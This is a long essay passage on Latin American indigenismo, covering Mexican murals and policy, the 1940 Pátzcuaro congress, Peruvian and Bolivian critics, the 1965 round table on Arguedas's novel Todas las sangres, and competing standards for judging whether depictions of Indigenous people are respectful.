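Painters could set the past beside the present more easily than novelists could. After the Mexican Revolution of 1910–1920, the education minister José Vasconcelos commissioned murals for public buildings, where people who could not read would see them. Between 1929 and 1935, Diego Rivera painted the history of Mexico around the main staircase of the National Palace. On one wall, the ancient peoples gather around the god Quetzalcoatl. The large central wall shows the Conquest and the wars that followed, and on the third wall Karl Marx points workers towards an industrial future. A visitor climbing the stairs sees a glorious Indigenous past, then a long injury, and finally Marx, another educated outsider, presented as the guide to the future.

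Indigenistas considered the contrast between past glory and present misery a form of homage because it praised the ancestors and blamed the conquerors. It also let them treat the ancestors as everyone's. Gamio often called the peoples who lived in the country before the Conquest "Mexicans", where others would have written Aztecs or Maya. At the First Inter-American Indigenist Congress, held in Pátzcuaro, Mexico, in April 1940, delegates agreed to honour Indians who had fought for freedom by laying flowers at the Mexico City statue of Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec ruler, and chose a delegate from Cuba to speak. The movement later brought Cuauhtémoc to Brazil, where, according to *Staging indianización/staging indigenismo* (Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido, 2022), celebrations of a Day of the Indian presented him as a hero of all Amerindians, although he had never ruled there.

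José Sabogal worked on a smaller scale in Peru. An ordinary viewer would find little in his *India Huanca* to show whether the woman lived in 1930 or 1830. She represents the timeless villager, who belongs to the land more than to any particular year. Politicians used the figure too. Cárdenas told the delegates at Pátzcuaro that the native races represented the earth itself and were an authentic manifestation of nature.

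Silence had more than one meaning in indigenista portraits. In the same speech, Cárdenas compared the Indian to a sphinx who hides the secret of his emotions, but he attributed this apparent indifference to "justified distrust". The Indian, he said, works fields that yield too little for his effort and looms that do not clothe him, and he overthrows dictators only to see new exploiters take their place. This explanation is much more respectful than a painter's hint of mystery because it gives the person a reason for his silence. A text that mentions the silence but not the reason omits the stronger part of the indigenista portrait.

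Indigenista images were also less uniform than the famous examples suggest. The 1940 congress led to a permanent Inter-American Indigenist Institute with its own journal, *América Indígena*. Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido describe how the journal combined a single emblem and stylistically similar engravings with photographs from ethnographic expeditions, government offices, tourist agencies and transport companies. The photographs did not present a single idea of the Indian. Someone who looked only at the engravings would think the movement's view was much more uniform than it was.

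### Gamio and the mixed nation

In Mexico, this portrayal of Indigenous peoples became a basis for government. Gamio, who had studied under the anthropologist Franz Boas at Columbia University, called anthropology the basic knowledge for good government. A year after *Forjando Patria* appeared, the revolutionary government made him head of a new Department of Anthropology. In 1922 he and his team published a study of the Teotihuacán valley that combined a census with research on the area's archaeology, physical types, folklore and economy. He planned similar volumes for the country's other regions. Gamio thought respect began with knowing the people one governed, and he faulted liberal lawmakers for copying European constitutions without learning about Mexico's own population.

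In one chapter he argues that no people can sensibly think its culture superior or impose it by force, but in another he describes the surviving traces of pre-Hispanic civilization as "anachronistic, inappropriate, and impractical". His example is an Indigenous expert on the movements of the sun and moon, who would once have been a respected astrologer-priest but would look ridiculous in a modern observatory. This also portrays the villager as timeless, but less flatteringly, as a survivor from a past age.

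Gamio's solution was *mestizaje*, the idea of a nation formed by racial and cultural mixing. Fernando Armstrong-Fumero, who translated the book into English, stresses that Gamio did not want Mexico to copy Europe. Gamio expected an intermediate culture to suit Mexico better than either the European or the Indigenous one. He also thought native crafts that had developed under colonial rule were more useful to the country than many imported technologies. He believed the cultures fused best when Indians took up new things gradually and adapted them to their own needs. He also promoted racial mixing and took an interest in eugenics, although many eugenicists abroad disapproved of race mixing. Vasconcelos gave *mestizaje* its most famous name, the "cosmic race", in 1925.

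Advocates of a mestizo future offered Indigenous people full membership of the nation, which the Díaz regime had not, but had already decided that they should become mestizo. Gamio took a similar approach to Emiliano Zapata's peasant army, which was at war with his political patrons in 1916. He found a core of legitimate Indigenous grievance in the movement but wanted to separate it from what he called banditry and from manipulation by reactionaries. Armstrong-Fumero takes this to mean that Gamio thought only the parts a paternalist state could absorb were worth saving.

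### What the delegates at Pátzcuaro meant by respect

Around 250 people from almost every country in the Americas attended the congress at Pátzcuaro. Cárdenas opened it by criticizing the usual formula, "incorporating the Indian into civilization", because people generally understood it as a plan to strip Indians of their languages, customs and deepest feelings. He proposed instead to bring universal culture to the Indian while respecting the Indian's "racial personality" and conscience. A few sentences later he said that the task was to Mexicanize the Indian, not to keep the Indian "Indian" or to indigenize Mexico. He evidently saw no contradiction, since in his view the nation would gain Indigenous virtues, such as tenacity and love of the land, while the Indian gained credit, irrigation, machinery and schools.

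The delegates defined "respect", which OpenAI's sentence on respect does not do. In Resolution XXXV, printed in Instituto Indigenista Interamericano's *Acta final del Primer Congreso Indigenista Interamericano* (1948), they asked governments to respect the "Indigenous personality", meaning Indigenous people's dignity, sensibility and moral interests, their "positive habits" of social organization and their typical cultural expressions. The word "positive", which recurs in other resolutions, limits which habits governments were asked to respect. The delegates did not specify who should decide which habits were positive, but since they addressed their recommendations to governments, officials would in practice have decided.

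Other resolutions show what the definition allowed:

| Subject | What the delegates recommended |
|---|---|
| Language | Native languages in the first stages of schooling, the national language in every Indigenous school |
| Law | Protection on grounds of cultural condition, never of race; judges to consult Indigenous customs |
| Social policy | Treat the Indian as "economically and socially weak" |
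| Traditional institutions | "Intelligent respect" and use of their positive elements, but no permanent role |
| Crafts | Preserve artistic authenticity while improving production and sales |
| Resettlement | Consider dignity and feelings; overcome resistance by taking leaders to see model colonies |

The delegates used "weak" as a reason for protection, though it sounds like an insult today, and elsewhere they demanded equal rights and opportunities for every group in the Americas. The row on resettlement is harder to defend, because it describes a community's refusal to move as an obstacle for planners to overcome. The problem with crafts is less obvious. A potter's work had to stay authentic and also sell better, so someone would have to decide which changes counted as improvements. Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido see a profound ambivalence throughout the movement between modernizing Indigenous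 life and promoting selected "cultural specificities".

Becker describes the congress as a gathering of non-Indians, which is broadly right, but some Indigenous people took part. The *Acta final* lists delegates from 19 Indigenous peoples who met in a special section on popular arts, among them the Cuna of Panama, the Mapuche of Chile, the Hopi of the United States and the Zapotec of Mexico. They wanted permanent exhibitions, freedom from customs duties, and a market larger than collectors and souvenir hunters. These requests were commercial and had little to do with ancient glory. The Indigenous representatives of Mexico separately asked for uniform local regulations wherever state borders divided a people. The list for the arts section names no Quechua or Aymara delegates, so it is not evidence of how Andean villagers wished to appear.

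Mexico made the programme permanent in 1948 by founding the National Indigenist Institute (INI). Anthropologists from Mexican universities staffed the institute, which helped set policy towards Indigenous peoples for about half a century. Its model of applied research was close to the one Gamio had proposed in 1916.

### Peru, where indigenistas were mostly critics of the state

Peruvian indigenistas were not backed by a revolution and seldom ran a ministry. The anarchist Manuel González Prada wrote essays against the abuses of landowners. In Cuzco, the anthropologist Luis Valcárcel predicted in the 1920s that a tempest passing through the Andes would free the Indians. José Carlos Mariátegui traced Indigenous poverty to the system of land tenure and argued that neither schooling nor moral appeals could cure it. The Tawantinsuyu Pro-Indigenous Rights Committee, named after the Quechua word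 for the Inca empire, rejected assimilation altogether and campaigned for Indigenous power. The glorious past was also used differently in Peru. Rivera painted it on the walls of Mexico's National Palace for the government in office, while Mariátegui drew on the communal values of the Incas to argue for a future socialism.

The contrast with Mexico has limits. By the mid-1930s Sabogal's opponents already regarded his style as official, and a critic of Lima could be comfortable with the social order in Cuzco. In 1944 officials in Cuzco revived Inti Raymi, the Inca festival of the June solstice. Becker reports that they did not allow Indigenous people to perform in it and required a form of Quechua that only the city's elite spoke. The organizers apparently thought that educated Cuzqueños could honour the Incas better than nearby villagers could.

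National policy caught up only under the military government of Juan Velasco Alvarado (1968–1975). His 1969 agrarian reform renamed Indigenous communities "peasant communities" as part of a plan to liberate them. His government also named its programmes after the Incas and the rebel leader Túpac Amaru, and in 1975 it made Quechua an official language. The same government thus treated both dropping an ethnic name and honouring an Indigenous language as forms of respect.

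## What critics said of indigenismo, and how it was defended

José Carlos Mariátegui, a defender of indigenismo, wrote in *Seven Interpretive Essays on Peruvian Reality* (1928) that mestizos wrote indigenista literature and that an Indigenous literature was still to come. Critics have often used this distinction against indigenismo, but Mariátegui meant it as a plea for leniency. He thought a critic could commit no greater injustice than to hastily condemn indigenista writing for its artifice.

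But Mariátegui separated authentic indigenistas, who worked, knowingly or not, for Indigenous people's political and economic claims, from writers who used Indigenous themes for exotic colour, in a passage quoted by Larsen (1996) in *Indigenismo y lo "postcolonial"*. On this view, an outsider earned the right to depict villagers by taking their side over land and labour, and painting their shawls accurately was not enough if the painter approved of the great estates.

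Larsen objects that Mariátegui assumed Indigenous people could not yet represent themselves. Larsen suggests that someone who knew Andean culture better than Mariátegui did would see that it never needed the indigenista as a go-between. There is evidence for this. The Livitaca delegates had published their letters in a Cuzco newspaper seven years earlier, and Quechua singers had a large repertoire that had developed without influence from Lima, but Mariátegui was looking for books. Coca Vargas (2023), in *National literature and indigenism?*, concludes that he excluded Indians as makers of literature and kept them only as a subject for indigenistas.

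Larsen also finds a contradiction in the argument. Mariátegui treated idealizing as a limitation of outsiders and expected it to disappear once insiders wrote. But everyone who depicts something has to choose what to include and how to shape it. A Quechua novelist must still choose a plot and decide which neighbours to leave out. The novel may be better informed than an outsider's, and its author better entitled to write it, but it still won't be a plain copy of village life.

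### Assimilation as the aim

Mexican critics were more concerned with policy than with authorship. In 1970, 22 years after the National Indigenist Institute was founded, Arturo Warman, Guillermo Bonfil Batalla and three other anthropologists published *De eso que llaman antropología mexicana* ("On What They Call Mexican Anthropology"). They accused their own profession of serving the state. Bonfil argued that the goal of indigenismo, put bluntly, was to make the Indian disappear. Officials promised to preserve what was valuable in Indigenous cultures, but he found no clear account of how they could do that while assimilating Indigenous people.

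This criticism applies even to a government with good intentions. It could build excellent schools and clinics in a district, honour local crafts, and still leave nobody there speaking the local language. The Pátzcuaro resolution on "positive habits" is open to the same objection.

In a 1972 article Bonfil went further and argued that "Indian" was a colonial category, describing a position that conquered peoples shared although they had no single culture in common. Canessa and Picq's *Savages and Citizens* (2024) extends a similar argument to world politics. Peoples such as the Kaqchikel and the Yanomami existed long before Europeans arrived, but the category "Indigenous" took shape in relation to colonizing states. If they are right, even a warm portrait of "the Indian" relies on the colonizer's way of grouping people, which a portrait of a weaver from Livitaca can avoid.

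Anthropologists took the argument to an international audience in 1971, at a symposium in Barbados on ethnic conflict in South America. Eleven of them signed a declaration calling for the liberation of Indigenous peoples from colonial domination. Its demands, as listed by Becker, included the defence of Indigenous territory and support for movements for self-government led by Indigenous people. The signatories criticized states, missionaries and their own discipline. They also described outsiders who claimed to lead or represent the struggle as practising a form of colonialism, although they were themselves writing about other people's liberation. Indigenous delegates took part in a second Barbados meeting in 1977.

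### Reinaga and the place of Indigenous writers

Fausto Reinaga, a Bolivian of Quechua and Aymara descent, thought mestizo authors were taking the place of Indigenous ones. *Indigenista Inquiries and the Formation of Cracks* (2026), the introduction to a book on indigenista and Indigenous writers, traces how he reached that view. Reinaga had belonged to communist parties with an indigenista programme and had written studies of mestizo intellectuals. The self-described indigenista governments that followed Bolivia's 1952 revolution disappointed him. In *El indio y los escritores de América* (1968), he dismissed indigenismo as a mestizo ideology and predicted that "Indian brains will appear, producing Indian thought", which would make way for an indianista literature.

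Mariátegui had denied that indigenismo would crowd out other currents in Peruvian literature, but Reinaga was concerned about its crowding out people. If a publisher wants one novel about the highlands this year and a lawyer from La Paz has written it, a villager's manuscript goes unpublished. The lawyer's novel may also create the readers who later buy the villager's. Publishers' lists and schoolbooks could show which happened more often.

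*Indigenista Inquiries* favours the second possibility, at least for ideas. Reinaga used revolutionary proposals from Mariátegui and Luis Valcárcel to build indianismo, which influenced the Indigenous mobilizations in Bolivia at the end of the century. His grievance against indigenistas still stands, even though he borrowed from them. He also called for "Indians of blood and spirit", a standard that might have excluded people of mixed ancestry who considered themselves Indigenous.

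### A divided form, and what remained of race

The Peruvian critic Antonio Cornejo Polar widened the argument from authors to include a book's readers, its form and the people it describes. In a 1978 essay he called indigenismo a heterogeneous literature, meaning that at least one of these elements belongs to a different social and cultural world from the rest. The writer, the readers and the form of the novel come from urban, Spanish-speaking Peru, while the people described live outside it. Clorinda Matto de Turner's novel fits this description. She wrote for readers who could influence the appointment of governors, and they did not include people like Marcela Yupanqui, the character who begs for help in the opening scene.

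Cornejo Polar thought the split reproduced the division of Peru itself and wasn't a defect that a more gifted author could remove. He valued works in which Quechua song or storytelling changed the novel's form. On his account, it makes little sense to condemn an indigenista book for not being an Indigenous one, though readers need to know which side it comes from. The same is true of a handout about villagers that a language model writes for a school in Lima.

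In *Racism, Revolution, and Indigenismo* (1990), the historian Alan Knight argued that Mexican indigenistas rejected the doctrine of Indian inferiority but still thought in racial terms, crediting Indians or mestizos with inborn virtues where earlier writers had seen inborn defects. But *raza* could also mean a people or a culture in the Spanish of the period, so the word alone is weak evidence of racial thinking. Knight's case is strongest where a writer expected character to be inherited, as Vasconcelos did with his "cosmic race".

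In her study of Cuzco, Marisol de la Cadena argues that the city's intellectuals stopped ranking people by biology and ranked them by education and conduct instead, which let them look down on villagers while denying any racism. Under this scheme, a villager who learned to read and moved to town no longer counted as an Indian. Many of the people she knew rejected this division and considered themselves both Indigenous and mestizo. Becker notes that even the radical Tawantinsuyu Committee, which agitated for Indigenous power, also kept a cultural notion of race.

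Alcida Ramos, an anthropologist who worked in Brazil, found a newer ideal among activists who did not want to assimilate Indigenous people. "The Hyperreal Indian" (1994) describes how organizations that defended Indigenous rights came to prefer a model Indian who was principled, long-suffering and incorruptible. Living leaders who bargained with officials or wanted money disappointed them. The model suited the organizations because it was easier to plan and raise funds for than actual people with quarrels and debts.

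Opponents of Indigenous movements can demand purity as well. In *Constitución y aporías del indigenismo global*, Fernández de Rota Irimia (2016) describes a 2013 dispute in Chile over a proposal to guarantee Senate seats for the Mapuche. One newspaper reader wanted blood tests for the claimants. Fernández de Rota Irimia argues that Indigenous politics generally has to present something necessarily contemporary as ancestral. A Mapuche lawyer with a laptop may therefore look inauthentic to both a hostile newspaper reader and a sympathetic charity.

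### The round table of 1965

Several of these disagreements came up on 23 June 1965, when the Instituto de Estudios Peruanos, a new research institute in Lima, brought together literary critics and social scientists to discuss *Todas las sangres* ("All the Bloods", 1964) with its author, José María Arguedas. He was a novelist and anthropologist of mestizo descent who had spent years of his childhood among Quechua-speaking servants and villagers. Valcárcel chaired the discussion and said almost nothing. The institute then mislaid the recording of the discussion. Until Arguedas, Bravo Bresani and colleagues' *¿He vivido en vano?* (1985) made the transcript public, people knew about the discussion mainly from attendees' recollections.

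The novel follows two brothers whose father has cursed them. Don Fermín, a mine owner, wants a strong Peruvian capitalism. Don Bruno rules his estate like a violent, devout father and fears any change. Rendón Willka, who has lived in the poor settlements of Lima and come home with political ideas, works with both. The conflict spreads to Lima and draws in foreign companies.

The literary critics attacked first. Sebastián Salazar Bondy admired the novel but thought it contained two doctrines that never joined, an Indigenous belief in a living, magical nature and a scientific account of class struggle. He considered it useless as evidence for sociology and complained that it left out the army and the Church. José Miguel Oviedo found it strange that Rendón Willka sided with Don Bruno, the old-fashioned landowner. Arguedas replied that each character saw the world according to his upbringing.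 Rendón Willka admires the moonlight on a colt and then tells the animal that a machine can do a hundred times its work. Arguedas also said that Rendón Willka does not choose Don Bruno but is deceiving everyone.

Salazar Bondy's remark about evidence hurt Arguedas more. If the book was not testimony, he answered, then "I have lived in vain, or I have not lived." The line, which later gave the transcript its title, was addressed to a literary critic before any social scientist had spoken. Arguedas also admitted that some details were not exact ethnography and reminded the others that readers can tell a novel from a treatise. These two replies are in tension, because a witness is responsible for the facts in a way that a storyteller is not.

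Henri Favre, a French social scientist, then objected that the novel divides highland society into castes, with Indians on one side and mestizos and whites on the other. He believed this order had vanished years before. He had spent about eighteen months in Huancavelica and found no Indians there, only exploited peasants. He thought Arguedas made Indians good by instinct and most others bad, and he expected the book to do more harm than good.

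Jorge Bravo Bresani, an engineer active in the institute, called the novel excellent and agreed with much of this. He argued that what people called Indian was largely a product of Spanish colonial rule, and that a person was always Indian in someone else's eyes. He thought the novel mixed conditions from 1900, 1920 and 1930 with those of the present. He was a socialist, but he thought socialism required free and rational cooperation, whereas Arguedas seemed to derive it from a primitive communal instinct.

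Arguedas answered with examples he had seen himself. A year earlier he had met four *pongos*, unpaid estate servants, cooking at the house of a Huancavelica landowner. They spoke no Spanish, received only food and went home when the landowner let them. About seven years before, in Cuzco, he had watched a man kiss a landlady's feet. Arguedas argued that if Favre wanted to drop the word "Indian", he would have to invent another, because "peasant" did not distinguish these men from Spanish-speaking farmers near the coast. He limited his description to Apurímac and Cuzco and acknowledged that Huancavelica might differ. He also denied that he had portrayed Rendón Willka as a saint, since Willka is an atheist, exploits the villagers' belief in mountain gods, and kills an enemy with a poisonous spider.

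Bravo Bresani read out a passage about "a republic of Indians" to show what Arguedas wanted for Peru. The participants took some time to establish that the speaker was a Christian Democrat in the novel. Arguedas protested that nobody should infer an author's opinions from a character's speech, but he conceded that he might have been "half fanaticized".

The sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who had come to listen, spoke last at Bravo Bresani's invitation. He agreed that much of what the novel described belonged to the past, but said that elements of caste survived within the newer class system and that social science had no word for the mixture. He faulted Arguedas for missing the transition from caste to class. In his study of peasant unions, Quijano had found only one Indian leader, who was himself becoming a *cholo*, a person of Indigenous origin who has taken on urban ways. It therefore seemed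 to him that an Indigenous solution to the peasants' problems would not work, though he was less sure than the others that Arguedas was proposing one.

### How the verdict changed

Arguedas's factual case looks stronger in the transcript than the social scientists' confidence would suggest. Favre said that he had met landowners and servants like the novel's in Huancavelica and doubted only the structure around them. When Arguedas pressed him on whether the caste order had disappeared, Favre said he did not know if it still existed in Peru, though he doubted it. Favre had known one region and Arguedas others. The objection about idealizing is harder to dismiss, since the murder by spider shows only that Rendón Willka is no saint, and Arguedas insisted that Rendón Willka was not an Indian.

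That last claim reflects an assumption nearly everyone at the table shared, that Indians stopped being Indian as they took up urban or political ways. Arguedas thought Rendón Willka had ceased to be an Indian because he reasoned like an atheist and a politician. Quijano counted a union leader with urban ways as someone leaving Indian life. By this definition there will be few Indian leaders, because people who learn to lead a union no longer count as Indian. De la Cadena's work makes the assumption easy to see now. A villager at the table might have challenged it in 1965, but the only villagers' views the group heard that evening were those of the four cooks, as Arguedas reported them.

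That night Arguedas wrote a despairing note. He wrote first about the end of his marriage and his doubts about another relationship, and then that two sociologists and an economist had almost proved his book harmful to Peru. He later began another novel, which was unfinished when he took his own life in 1969 after years of depression. The note is evidence that the criticism wounded him, but not that the round table caused his death.

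The participants began to revise the verdict within a week. Oviedo complained in a newspaper that the sociologists had taken over the discussion and treated a novel as a treatise. Quijano replied in a public letter that Oviedo and Salazar Bondy had raised the sociological objection themselves. Quijano called *Todas las sangres* the most important narrative work yet attempted on Peruvian society, but argued that readers could check it against research because Arguedas claimed to offer an image of the whole country. He pointed out that Arguedas had once denounced another writer's novel for falsifying reality.

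By 1985 Alberto Escobar, the critic who had opened the 1965 discussion, saw blindness on all sides. In the introduction to Arguedas and colleagues' volume, he wrote that the sociologists had lacked the concepts they needed, while Arguedas had appealed to both personal experience and ethnographic authority. *Todas las sangres*, a later essay that shares the novel's title, defends Arguedas more strongly. It argues that the panel mistook a possible world for a sociological document, and that the novel presents society as it should be. This defends the book against Favre's criticism but conflicts with Arguedas's own statement to the panel that he had shown what he had lived.

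Other scholars find a political programme in the novel. *Mariátegui y Arguedas* treats it as a dramatization of Mariátegui's Indo-American socialism, which would make the evening partly a quarrel among socialists over whether village traditions could help build a new society. Quijano later moved closer to Arguedas on race, which he came to treat as a basic principle by which colonial societies classify people. He took some of that idea from Mariátegui.

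Sympathy for Arguedas has since become the usual position. According to *La literatura arquetípica de José María Arguedas*, it is now commonplace in the field to explain why his contemporaries misunderstood him. Peru's central bank put his portrait on a banknote in 2022. None of this settles whether he portrayed his villagers as too good, and the explanations can obscure how much he conceded that night.

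### The case for indigenismo

Indigenous people used indigenista institutions for their own purposes. The artisans who went to Pátzcuaro in 1940 asked for exhibitions and customs exemptions. Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido recount that the Ecuadorian Federation of Indians joined artists and officials in a debate over the difference between art that Indigenous people made and art that they merely inspired, a distinction Mariátegui had drawn earlier.

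People can use an institution without approving of it, and one person's purpose may differ from the village's. The anthropologist Jan Rus found that in highland Chiapas, young bilingual men whom Mexican officials had recruited as scribes in the 1930s won real gains over land and labour. They were active participants in the policy, but some later became local bosses who invoked tradition against their rivals and drove out neighbours.

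Defenders also argue that critics describe one part of a varied movement. Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido observe that most studies have concentrated on the drive to modernize and assimilate Indigenous people and have neglected the promotion of Indigenous arts and institutions. Their own evidence on this promotion is mixed. The Inter-American Indigenist Institute recorded and valued Indigenous music, but in doing so it came to locate authenticity in the archive rather than in the communities. In Brazil, public celebrations of Indigenous heroes exalted indigenistas more than Indigenous people.

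Indigenistas in Peru also differed politically. *Universality and Utopia in 20th Century Peruvian Indigenismo* (Sacilotto, 2018) disputes the usual description of the literature as regional writing that vindicates the rural Indian, and places Mariátegui and Arguedas in a socialist tradition with universal aims. Some critics leave little room for such variety. Becker defines indigenismo as outsiders' constructions of Indigenous peoples, made from paternalism or to advance the outsiders' own agendas. This makes the criticism true by definition, and it fits badly with the Tawantinsuyu Committee, which Becker counts as a radical wing of the movement.

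*Indigenista Inquiries* offers the most ambitious recent defence. It calls criticism that sees only assimilation "exhausted" and argues that indigenista writers opened cracks in the national order that Indigenous writers later widened. The argument explains Reinaga well. But the study covers indigenistas chosen because they attacked the national projects of their day, so they can't represent the whole movement. The category is also wide enough to include *Pueblo enfermo* ("Sick People", 1909), a gloomy diagnosis of national degeneration by the Bolivian novelist Alcides Arguedas. A book like this still insults Indigenous writers even if they can draw strength from it.

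Critics also had political programmes. Several speakers in 1965 were socialists who expected class to replace caste, so a novel that found hope in the village commune was politically inconvenient for them. In 1996, six years after running for president of Peru on a free-market platform, Mario Vargas Llosa published *La utopía arcaica* ("The Archaic Utopia"), a critique of indigenista fiction and ideology. Yet Montoya, in *Todas las sangres*, quotes him as naming Arguedas the exception in a list of favourite authors that included hardly any Peruvians. Warman, one of the Mexican rebels of 1970, ran the National Indigenist Institute from 1988 to 1992.

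A critic's politics give readers a reason to check the critic's arguments, but they matter more for some arguments than for others. Favre's hopes for Peru had no bearing on whether his claim about Huancavelica was true. His prediction that the novel would do harm depended much more on the political future he wanted.

### What is agreed and what is not

Points that each side concedes to the other are a good guide to what scholars now broadly accept. *Indigenista Inquiries*, which is sympathetic to indigenismo, describes it as essentially a movement of mestizos and *criollos* (people of Spanish descent). Becker, a critic, grants that it helped bring Indigenous concerns into public debate. Few would now deny that official Mexican policy aimed to absorb Indigenous people into a mixed nation, that indigenismo took several forms, or that Indigenous people were writing and organizing while indigenistas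 spoke about them. A textbook or an AI model can state these points as fact, without attributing them to particular scholars.

The following questions remain open, and an answer to any of them needs an attribution:

| Question | One answer | A rival answer | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was assimilation the core of the movement? | Yes, for Bonfil and Becker | It was one side of a lasting ambivalence, for Giraudo and Gallardo-Saborido | Records of what indigenista institutes funded outside Mexico |
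| Did indigenistas hold back Indigenous authors? | They occupied the authors' place, for Reinaga | They supplied ideas to adapt or overturn, for *Indigenista Inquiries* | Publishers' lists, prizes and school readers |
| Did the turn from biology to culture end racial ranking? | It continued in new terms, for Knight and de la Cadena | It removed the main argument for innate inferiority, as Gamio hoped | How schools, courts and employers treated people |
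| Would Indigenous authors be free of idealizing? | Largely, for Mariátegui | No one who depicts anything is, for Larsen | Comparison of insiders' and outsiders' work on the same place |
| Must a novel about a people match the social record? | Yes, where its author claims to portray the society, for Quijano | No, because it creates a possible world, for the essay *Todas las sangres* | Probably no further facts, since the dispute is over what fiction owes its subjects |

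## Which standard of respect could claim authority

Better records could show how often publishers chose a lawyer's novel over a villager's, but judging whether a novelist who makes villagers patient and good has respected them requires a standard. Six standards have a serious claim to authority: the standard of the depiction's own time, the consensus of scholars today, the depicted group's own standard, the standard of the user or audience, a minimum taken from human rights, and plain description that leaves the judging to others. Indigenismo is a good test case because these standards lead to different judgments of it.

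### Then and now

The main argument for judging a depiction by the standard of its own time is that people can act only on ideas available to them. In 1889 Clorinda Matto de Turner could not have consulted the objections that Guillermo Bonfil Batalla published in 1970, and it seems unfair to fault her for missing them. Judged against the contempt around them, Matto and José Sabogal both did well.

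But a period rarely has only one standard, as the Livitaca delegates showed when they answered the cannibalism charge of 1921. People who appeal to "the standard of 1921" usually mean the standard of those who owned the newspapers. A defender of period standards can reply that the relevant standard is the best thinking available at the time, whoever held it. This answers the objection but makes the test stricter. The Tawantinsuyu Committee rejected assimilation in the 1920s, so a Peruvian indigenista who favoured it then can't claim that nobody had thought of an alternative.

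The standard of a depiction's own time also covers less than it seems to. It applies the standard of 1930 to the print Sabogal made that year, but a handout about the 1930s that a teacher orders today is a depiction made today, so the present standard applies to it.

Present-day scholars have read the letters, the novels and each other's corrections, which is a good reason to prefer their consensus to a painter's intuition. But deferring to scholars in 1940 would very probably have meant endorsing indigenismo. Delegates from almost every country in the Americas supported the programme at Pátzcuaro, anthropologists later staffed the institute that carried it out in Mexico, and the profession's best-known revolt against it came thirty years after Pátzcuaro. A writer who followed the experts of 1940 would have described villagers as "economically and socially weak" people with some positive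 habits worth keeping.

Defenders of scholarship can answer that later scholars exposed much of the error, and that a method that can reveal its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that can't. This is fair for factual questions that researchers can settle, such as who wrote to the newspapers and what an institute paid for. But whether a policy of absorption respected anyone is a different kind of question. The anthropologists of 1940 had no special evidence about it, and the policy created jobs for their profession. Today's agreement that official indigenismo was paternalistic deserves more weight to the extent that Indigenous critics such as Fausto Reinaga helped to form it.

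### The people shown and the people reading

Villagers and their descendants have to live with how others see them, and they know better than outsiders which words people use to insult them. This gives the group's own standard a strong claim to authority, especially where outsiders produced most of the record. Indigenismo has a mixed record by this standard. Reinaga dismissed the movement, the artisans at Pátzcuaro asked it for exhibitions, and the miners of Morococha paid for a different kind of picture.

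Groups also have interests to protect. A nation may find it disrespectful to mention its army's massacres, and a church may feel the same about its priests' abuses. If the group's standard had complete authority, the people with most to hide would decide what everyone else could read. The answer is to give the group more authority on some subjects than on others. A people's view can be close to decisive on its name, on forms of address and on ceremonies it keeps private, but on the events of 1921 it is one account among several. Similarly, a customer of an Andean portrait studio could decide how his picture was retouched, but not what colour his skin was. Members may disagree even about the name, which raises the separate problem of who speaks for the group.

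Two arguments also support the audience's standard. A tribute fails if its readers take it as an insult, and an adult who asks for a particular style doesn't normally have to justify the request. Matto acted on something like this standard when she wrote for readers who could influence the choice of governors and portrayed Marcela as someone they could pity.

If the audience's standard had authority, an audience that despised a group would be entitled to a contemptuous portrait. Some newspaper readers in 1921 were content to see a group portrayed as cannibals. Defenders could limit the standard to readers of good will, but they would need another standard to identify those readers. The audience's standard can still claim authority over how a portrait is written, because a reader's background affects which words need explaining and which will offend by accident. But even writing to suit an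 audience in this way can distort a portrait. In seeking her readers' pity, Matto left Marcela without a plan of her own.

### A minimum, and a refusal to judge

Governments that agree on little else have endorsed the idea that all people are equal in dignity. A writer who relies on human rights therefore doesn't have to settle questions of taste, and can defend a person against her own community as well as against outsiders. But human rights set a minimum standard that excludes few depictions. It rules out the cannibal story but allows Sabogal's print and nearly all the indigenista novels.

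An international standard is also less independent of its period than its defenders would like. In 1957 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 107, which made governments responsible for the "progressive integration" of Indigenous populations into national life. Indigenistas could have cited it in their support. The organization replaced it in 1989 with Convention 169 to remove the assimilationist orientation of the earlier text.

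A minimum standard can become more demanding and still be a minimum. In the 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, the UN General Assembly recognized a right not to suffer forced assimilation. It also called for education and public information to reflect the dignity and diversity of Indigenous cultures "appropriately". This clause applies directly to a school handout, but it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate, which is what the handout's writer wants to know.

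A cautious writer might therefore give up judging, report what people wore, owed and said, and let the pupils decide. Other people can check such a text, and it avoids moralizing. On indigenismo, the writer would report only who painted what and who objected.

Yet a writer who declines to judge still chooses which facts to include. One paragraph could state that many Andean villagers in the 1930s went barefoot, spoke no Spanish and owed labour to landowners. Another could state that villagers wrote to newspapers, appeared in court and paid photographers for portraits. Both would be true and free of praise or blame, but they would give pupils different impressions of the villagers. The writer also has to choose a noun. At the 1965 round table, Henri Favre said "peasants" and José María Arguedas said "Indians", and each word committed its speaker to one side of the argument.

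A defender of description can accept all this and still prefer it, because some selections of facts are better than others. The writer can include the facts each side considers most important and explain the choice. That is good practice, but it depends on a judgement about what matters, so the writer still needs a standard.

### Why respect resists a checklist

Part of the difficulty lies in the concept of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers call a concept *thick* when applying it seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. Accusing people of infidelity criticizes them, but the accusation fails if they broke no agreement. "Right" and "good" are thin by comparison, since they convey an evaluation and very little description.

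"Respectful" seems to be a thick term, meaning that it both evaluates and describes. A critic who calls Sabogal's print *India Huanca* respectful approves of it and also makes a claim about it that could turn out to be false, for instance if letters showed that he meant it as a joke.

Anyone drafting a rule would like to list the features of a respectful depiction and then tell people to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* describes an obstacle to this that philosophers call shapelessness. A person can be cruel by hurting an animal, mocking someone who is easily wounded, or leaving a friend off a guest list, yet it is hard to say what these acts share without using the idea of cruelty. Respectful portraits are just as varied. They might show a sitter in festival dress, in a borrowed suit, or in rags above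 a caption that names the landowner responsible.

Philosophers dispute how much this proves. Pain is not an evaluative concept, but it may be equally hard to define without the word "pain", so shapelessness alone doesn't show that description and evaluation are inseparable. A checklist could still handle most ordinary cases, but someone who had learned only the checklist would probably go wrong on new ones.

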